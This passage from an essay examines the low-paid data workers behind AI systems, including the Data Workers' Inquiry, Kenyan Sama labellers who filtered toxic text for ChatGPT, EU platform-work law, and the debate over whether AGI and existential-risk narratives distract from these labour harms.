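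Three Meta moderators in Germany, employed by the Canadian contractor Telus Digital, rewrote Marx's questionnaire for their own workplace and used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. They named both companies despite having signed strict confidentiality agreements. To avoid recognition, they used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted and spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan platform worker in Colombia, put her own name on her animated film but left out the names of the platforms. She wrote the script with other workers from the Facebook and WhatsApp groups she relies on in a job with little legal protection.

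Some of the inquiries address Miceli's earlier question of how working conditions affect data. Yasser Alrayes in Syria and a worker in Brazil who uses the name Ruba made films that link poor conditions and insufficient training to data quality.

The Data Workers' Inquiry has grown since the Weizenbaum Institute counted 15 community researchers in four countries for a period ending in November 2024. Miceli counted 16 published pieces in May 2025, and later that year she and her colleagues reported 25 workers and 21 works. In August 2026, the project's home page listed 24 inquiries.

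### How far the testimony reaches

Workers can ask colleagues things that an outsider could not. Their reports are good evidence that particular abuses happened, but not of how common those abuses are. The organisers recruited people who were already active in unions, works councils or similar groups, partly because such people know better how to deal with retaliation. This is a sensible precaution, but workers with grievances are also more likely to organise, so the reports may make the industry look worse than it is for most workers. But workers in the worst positions may be too frightened or isolated to join anything.

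The size of the whole workforce is uncertain too. Miceli told Dachwitz, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, that the World Bank counts between 154 million and 435 million data workers. But the bank's estimate covers all online gig work, including jobs such as translation and web design.

A survey could give a better idea of how common the problems are. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) describes a seven-month partnership between a union of African content moderators and PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation. They mapped the companies involved and wrote a questionnaire for workers. But the union distributed it through its own network, so the answers probably have a similar slant.

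The organisers also influence the pieces they publish. Miceli wanted the pieces to be clear to a broad audience, but she writes that every edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal". The organisers also have not settled whether their Marxist method has room for the views of one community researcher, who supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism.

The work harmed some of the researchers as well. Ranta found it traumatic to revisit the women's accounts of sexual violence. The organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the others, and Miceli wishes they had done so earlier.

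### Organising and the law

Miceli wants research to support action, but workers had begun some of that action without her. The fund for the stranded women is the clearest result of the project, since Ranta learned of their situation through her inquiry. Miceli also writes that the project supported the moderators at Telus when they founded their works council, which in Germany is an elected employee body with legal rights to information and consultation. But according to Miceli and colleagues, the council already existed when the three joined, so the project supported it but did not create it. Data workers in Kenya also decided to form the Data Labelers Association before asking for help. The organisers then helped to arrange its launch and asked other groups to support it.

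The project helped organise a panel of data workers at the European Parliament. Fuentes Anaya testified to the Parliament on behalf of her network, and Miceli read out a letter containing the Telus moderators' demands at a hearing. Miceli and colleagues say such results show WIRM can help influence legislation, but they name no law that changed because of it. The main EU law on platform work cannot be an example, because the Parliament approved it in April 2024, a week before Miceli announced the project.

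Miceli told Dachwitz that most of the workers want better pay, more stable contracts and more support, including psychological support for moderators. She also said people should stop asking whether $2 an hour is a lot in Kenya and ask why companies with billions in revenue do not pay more. The documentation studies also recommend that employers tell workers what a project pays and what it is for. In 2021, Miceli and colleagues argued that legislation should take account of the relationship between clients and contractors instead of treating each company in isolation.

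The EU's Platform Work Directive meets some of these demands for some workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons when software contributed to a decision to close an account or refuse payment. Juan, the Venezuelan platform worker who lost his account and his earnings without learning why, lacked these protections.

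The directive would not have helped him, however, because it covers only work done inside the EU, wherever the platform or client is based. Someone in Caracas who labels images for a German client gets no protection from it. It also offers little to the staff of BPO companies. The Telus moderators are already employees, so the presumption gives them nothing new, and the rules on automated management apply to them only if their employer counts as a "digital labour platform". A contractor that uses software to monitor people and assign their work might fit that definition, but this is open to dispute.

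Another EU law could do more for workers abroad. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, including those outside Europe. But in December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and to delay it until July 2029. Until then, a data worker in Nairobi depends mainly on the national law of Kenya or the client's country.

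## Do AGI narratives hide the labour behind AI?

In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Miceli and two DAIR colleagues, Williams and Gebru, published the essay *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine Noema. They wrote that superintelligent machines with their own agency are "far from reality", and that talk of them distracts the public from the harm AI systems already do. They also argued that supposedly autonomous systems depend on millions of underpaid people. AI ethics had mostly tried to remove bias from data and make models more transparent. They wanted the field to focus on supporting workers who organise across borders.

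Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a company can underpay the people who label its data however capable its product is.

### Who said what at DAIR

People other than Miceli wrote the DAIR texts that most directly attack talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR published a reply by Gebru and three of her co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, including the exploitation of workers.

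In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. The testing argument is stronger, because a belief's origins do not show whether it is false.

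In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term that helps executives raise money and avoid accountability. Alex Hanna is DAIR's director of research, but Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, so this is not strictly a statement by the institute.

Miceli has said little about human extinction in her own name. She told Garabano that people should treat AI's problems as problems of concentrated power. According to Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry*, she told an audience in Buenos Aires in 2025 that the industry exploits creative work, labour and natural resources, and that a few companies are gaining the power to decide what counts as true. But she takes some lethal uses of AI seriously. She said in an interview with National Geographic, quoted in BGR's *Milagros Miceli, A World Expert In AI, Doesn't Use ChatGPT*, that the drones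 people fly for fun distract from the drones that kill.

Her 2023 essay with Adrienne Williams, a DAIR researcher and former Amazon delivery driver, comes closer to the debate on existential risk. Williams and Miceli wrote that any present or future harm from AI results directly from deliberate human decisions. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who describes AI as a force of nature. But people can deliberately build something without foreseeing what it will do, and many researchers who worry about losing control of AI have this in mind.

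### The workers who filtered text for ChatGPT

The best-documented case of hidden labour behind a chatbot became public three months after the Noema essay, in Perrigo's (2023) *TIME* investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the roughly three dozen Sama employees who did the work.

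OpenAI had trained its earlier model GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and the model sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Cleaning that much material by hand would have taken even hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI built a detector. From November 2021, it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, and three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI trained the detector on these labels and built it into ChatGPT, where it could block harmful answers before they reached the user. OpenAI also used the work to help remove such text from training data. This labelling was separate from ranking answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

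The three parties gave Perrigo different accounts of the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time | OpenAI understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling |

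OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, but would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. The evidence on pay is strong because payslips and contracts support it. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, but four interviews don't show how many of their colleagues had the same experience.

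The documents also illustrate Miceli's earlier question about who decides what a label means. A worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through, and the document records no answer.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after it had begun collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project. A billing document listed some of the 1,400 images it delivered as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work started. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, and that it had never wanted such material and had not opened the files. Employees said managers had also attributed the decision to *TIME*'s earlier report about Sama's work for Facebook. When Sama told the labellers that it wanted to protect them from such content, some replied that the work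 was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs.

### Do companies hide the work on purpose?

Miceli said in Buenos Aires that companies deliberately conceal this labour to avoid costs and responsibility. The sociologist Antonio Casilli likewise told Shaikh (2026), in *Exploited Data Workers Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”*, that AI companies purposely hide data workers.

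Some evidence fits the claim that AGI narratives hide the labour behind AI. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies, and many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements. But companies also keep suppliers secret from competitors, so secrecy alone does not show that the aim is to hide the workers. OpenAI has also disclosed some of this labour. Its 2022 paper on RLHF, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported that about 40 contractors had written and ranked answers. Ordinary ChatGPT users would probably never hear of these workers, although specialists could read about them the year the chatbot came out.

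Miceli's stronger examples are products in which people do part of the work while the product is running. She told National Geographic that Amazon's cashierless shops had relied on people in poorer countries to monitor the system. She told Genoud (2026), in *Empleo en la era IA*, about Kenyan men who answer messages as "virtual girlfriends" while users believe they are confiding in a machine. She also mentioned a centre in the Philippines where workers watch screens to make sure self-driving cars do not kill anyone.

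Some of these cases are more deceptive than others. The user of a virtual girlfriend pays for a machine but is talking to a person, whereas a self-driving car can still do most of the driving if the worker monitoring it steps in only occasionally. Miceli concludes that AI hides workers rather than replacing them, and complains that layoffs attributed to AI make the news while later rehiring does not. Her examples show that companies sometimes exaggerate automation, but showing that AI hides workers more often than it replaces them would require counting both.

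### Who trains chatbots now?

The work has continued since Sama left this part of the market. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that underpaid workers in Kenya still train AI systems, moderate content and staff sex chatbots. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, describes similar complaints from data workers in the United States: low wages, unpaid training, unclear evaluations and sudden loss of access to work. The workers also value the flexibility. Because the report comes from a union and is based on workers' own accounts, it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

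Developers now also need specialists, because a person without medical training cannot reliably judge a chatbot's medical answer. Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. The 2022 picture of an "army" recruited from impoverished populations describes only part of today's workforce. A doctor who rates answers in the evening can usually turn the work down, but a Venezuelan who needs the money for insulin often cannot. Both may lack a stable contract or any say in the task.

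Estimates of the whole workforce still vary widely. Casilli puts it at more than 160 million people and Genoud at 400 million, a figure he takes from the World Bank's broad count of online gig work.

### Is superintelligence still far from reality?

The claim about capabilities has held up worst. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. Bounded linear operators are well-behaved transformations of a space. The problem asks whether every such operator *T* on a separable complex Hilbert space *H* with infinitely many dimensions has a closed subspace *M*, larger than {0} and smaller than *H*, that *T* maps into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved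 the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This does not mean that AI can now do everything people can. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task taken from its own work. But a system that settles a famous open problem is much closer to superintelligence than anything that existed in 2022. Superintelligence is also different from sentience, since the proof is correct whether or not Claude has any experiences. The Noema essay treated the two almost as one idea, citing a Google engineer who believed that a chatbot was sentient.

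Hanna and Bender rely more on the vagueness of the word AGI than on what AI cannot do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Such definitions let a company announce or postpone AGI as it suits, but people can measure what a system does without agreeing on the word. Hanna and Bender also call chatbots programs that are good at predicting words from other words. That describes how a language model produces text, but it sets no clear limit on what the text can contain, and the text may include a new proof.

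Dependence on human labour also does not limit what a system can do. People can often recognise a good result more easily than they can produce one, so raters can push a model towards better answers than they could have written. Training also combines the knowledge of many people, each of whom knows only a small part of it. In mathematics and programming, software can check some results, which lets a model practise on problems that no rater could solve.

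There are exceptions. If a person in Nairobi is writing the chatbot's messages, the product can do only what that person can do. And when only human judgement is available to check a model's answers, raters who miss a convincing mistake may train the model to repeat it. In general, though, the Kenyan labels show that people made ChatGPT safer to use, not that it was less capable than it seemed. It had more than a million users within a week of its release, far more than three dozen labellers could have answered themselves.

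### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this claim holds for public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

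People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, they rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. In the third study, people in all groups considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

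In the second study, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such drop. The experiments are good evidence against a large, general effect on opinion, but they do not rule out a small one.

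Hoes and Gilardi's findings are weaker evidence against the Noema essay's claims. Williams, Miceli and Gebru complained that stories about rogue machines attract the attention of news outlets. An experiment that gives every participant five headlines cannot show which stories editors would otherwise have published, or whether foundations, researchers and legislators give less money or time to present harms. The immediate risks that Hoes and Gilardi discuss include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not the pay of data workers, and a person can remain worried about bias without ever learning that data workers exist.

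The critics give examples of AGI narratives influencing policy but have not measured the effect. Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI helped to motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had passed. That example concerns people who promise abundance, whereas the signatories of the pause letter feared catastrophe and wanted more restrictions on AI companies. The timing of European law also counts against a simple trade-off between attention to extinction risk and protection for workers, since the European Parliament approved the directive on platform work in April 2024, when warnings of extinction were already prominent. It is unknown whether the Parliament would have passed a stronger law without those warnings.

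People who take existential risk seriously reply that concern about one danger usually adds to concern about others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on opinions and concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than such an experiment can support. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, argues instead that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is as bad in expectation as the certain death of eight million.

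The conclusion depends on whether anyone can estimate such a probability. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. The survey only collects opinions, but it shows that the worry is not confined to executives with something to sell. A person who accepts the argument can still want Sama's workers to be paid better. Gilardi takes this middle position in the University of Zurich's summary of the study, saying the debate should not be "either-or".

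Campaigning on extinction may also be less effective than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If they are right, talk of catastrophe does little to distract the general public, though its effect on governments may differ.

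### Hype and the threat to workers

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer criticize the sceptics from a pro-labour position. They define hype as a claim that an AI tool can do something it can't, and they agree with Bender and Hanna that much of this talk is advertising. But the advertising is aimed at investors and employers. To a worker, the claim that AI can do her job is a threat, and it can hold down her wages even if the tool is mediocre.

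Blix and Glimmer compare AI to fast fashion. Cheap clothes took over much of the market without being as good as the old ones, and a cheap AI service could do the same without matching a skilled professional. An employer might have one licensed therapist supervise ten chat windows, or replace trained programmers with people who have a few weeks' training. Blix and Glimmer support this with an economic argument and some imagined examples, not data on wages. Still, their argument shows a weakness in telling workers that the machines are less capable than advertised. This offered limited comfort in 2022 and is worse advice now, because the machines can do much more.

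This objection applies only partly to Miceli. She told National Geographic that AI could leave people with duller, less secure and worse-paid jobs. The Noema essay also warns that Amazon might use data from its warehouse workers and drivers to replace them. But it describes replacing human workers as an executives' utopia that is far from reality, which makes the warning sound less urgent than it is.

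Williams, Miceli and Gebru also argue that if companies could not exploit workers, they would spread harmful systems more slowly. The ChatGPT contracts do not support this. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Raising the labellers' take-home pay to $15 an hour, the rate for American contractors on ChatGPT, would have cost a little over $200,000 more. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a $10 billion investment, so better wages would hardly have slowed it down. Sama's early withdrawal did not prevent ChatGPT's release either.

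Workers might have more influence if they refused work together, especially with the support of engineers, who are harder to replace. The essay's main example is Amazon, where more than 8,700 corporate employees signed a letter in 2019 demanding climate action. The company later announced a plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. It fired two of the organisers only after their group invited corporate staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions early in the pandemic. The US labour board found the dismissals illegal. The timing suggests that Amazon feared an alliance between corporate and warehouse workers, though a single case cannot show that such an alliance would change how companies build AI.
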